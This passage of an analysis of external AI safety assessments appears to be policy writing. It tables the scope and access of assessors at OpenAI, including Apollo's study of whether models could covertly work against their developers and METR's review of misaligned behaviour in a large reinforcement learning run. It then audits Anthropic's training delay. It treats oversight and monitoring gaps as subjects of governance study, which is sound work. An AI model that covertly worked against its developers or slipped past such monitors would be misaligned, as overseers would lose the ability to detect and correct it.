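| METR and Redwood (pilot) | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report |
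| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, with an account of how any redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
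| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs from the model's internals | Model internals, through its own platform | Lessons as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

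The terms for publication have improved since the pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before it publishes something it learned only from talking to employees, but it can say if OpenAI declines to give one.

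The assessors' access still falls far short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, though staff can give the company's own models access to it.

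The engagements are also short. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a longer visit planned for early 2027. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreement covers a single run. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. That worry justifies company laptops and some redactions, but the company can still check what an assessor publishes, so it doesn't explain why an assessor should need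 permission to hear from an employee who wants to talk.

For someone interested in research priorities, the larger gap is in what the four will examine. They will look at models, tests and monitors, but Mowshowitz points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None will ask why the company chose its largest reinforcement learning run over another use of the same chips, or whether it has kept any limit on its research. A review of how Anthropic divides its computing power would have come closer to covering such choices, but Anthropic dropped it from METR's work there.

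An assessor could check a research decision without learning how any method works, using the dated decision, the list of exceptions, and the number of chips assigned to the affected project before and after. The assessor could also ask the lab to attest in writing that no training run in the past quarter exceeded a stated limit. The lab would reveal almost nothing by confirming this, and the public could learn something from a refusal.

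The law could require more. Mathur reports that legislation Amodei proposed on 30 November would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a frontier model, and would let regulators block internal training as well as release. Outsiders would then be involved before the training run, though still after the lab had chosen its research direction.

### A worked check of Anthropic's delay

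Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January is a good test case because the company has released several details about it. The first three rows of the table list signs that an announced decision is real, and the other three list signs that it is not.

| Sign | Evidence so far | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power moved | Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others; it has given no figure for chips | Staff yes, chips unknown |
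| A cost borne | At least six weeks, in an industry where leading labs are a few months apart | Real, though smaller-scale research recovers some of the time |
| An end condition | January at the earliest, later if Amodei isn't satisfied | A date, but no public test |
| Relabelled projects | Some of the safety work improves training environments and pretraining data | Possible |
| A wide exemption for safety work | The delay bars the start of one kind of run, whatever its purpose | Absent here, though present in the 14-day wait |
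| A threshold changed when reached | No threshold prompted the delay | Nothing yet; check in January |

The largest unknown is how the chips were used. If Anthropic had reserved 100,000 of them for the run, that would come to 4.2 million chip-days over six weeks. If those chips went to safety experiments or customers, the company gave up capability research. If they went to reinforcement learning on existing models, it swapped one kind of capability work for another, and the delay is smaller than it looks. An assessor with access to the scheduling records could find out how they were used in a day or two.

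Relabelling is harder to detect, because the new label may be accurate. Anthropic took most of the first group of staff from teams that build capabilities, and Mathur reports that the company is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. An engineer who built environments in October could be building them for an alignment team in December. Better environments probably make the model safer, but they also make it more capable. A fair count would compare each person's work before and after the move. If 150 people changed teams and 60 of them still do much the same job, only 90 should count as transfers.

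The weakest part of the delay is its end condition. Amodei said the delay was meant to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He decides whether the company has met that standard, and he also answers to shareholders who are waiting for the next model. Anthropic has fixed 18,000 security issues, which is evidence of work, but nobody outside the company can tell how many remain or how many would be too many. Anthropic could repair the end condition before January by letting someone else decide when to restart, or by publishing the tests it must pass.

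A lab can also claim a competitive loss more easily than outsiders can verify one. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has said that its September stop hurt it competitively and that it made the decision without knowing whether other labs held to comparable standards. OpenAI's perplexity scores might show the loss as a delay in the curve, but outsiders can't confirm the scores because they come from tests on the company's private code. Anthropic's share prospectus, which lists its delay as a risk to investors, is better evidence.

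The only part of the November announcement that governs the choice of research is Anthropic's review of significant algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. A lab would need such a check to turn down a looped architecture, and the review could continue after the delay ends. An outsider checking whether the review works would ask how many advances the reviewers have rejected or sent back, and who can overrule them. A record of twenty approvals and no refusals would be hard to interpret, since all twenty methods might have been harmless. An assessor could then secretly submit a method known to make a model's reasoning less readable, such as heavy compression, and see whether the reviewers catch it.
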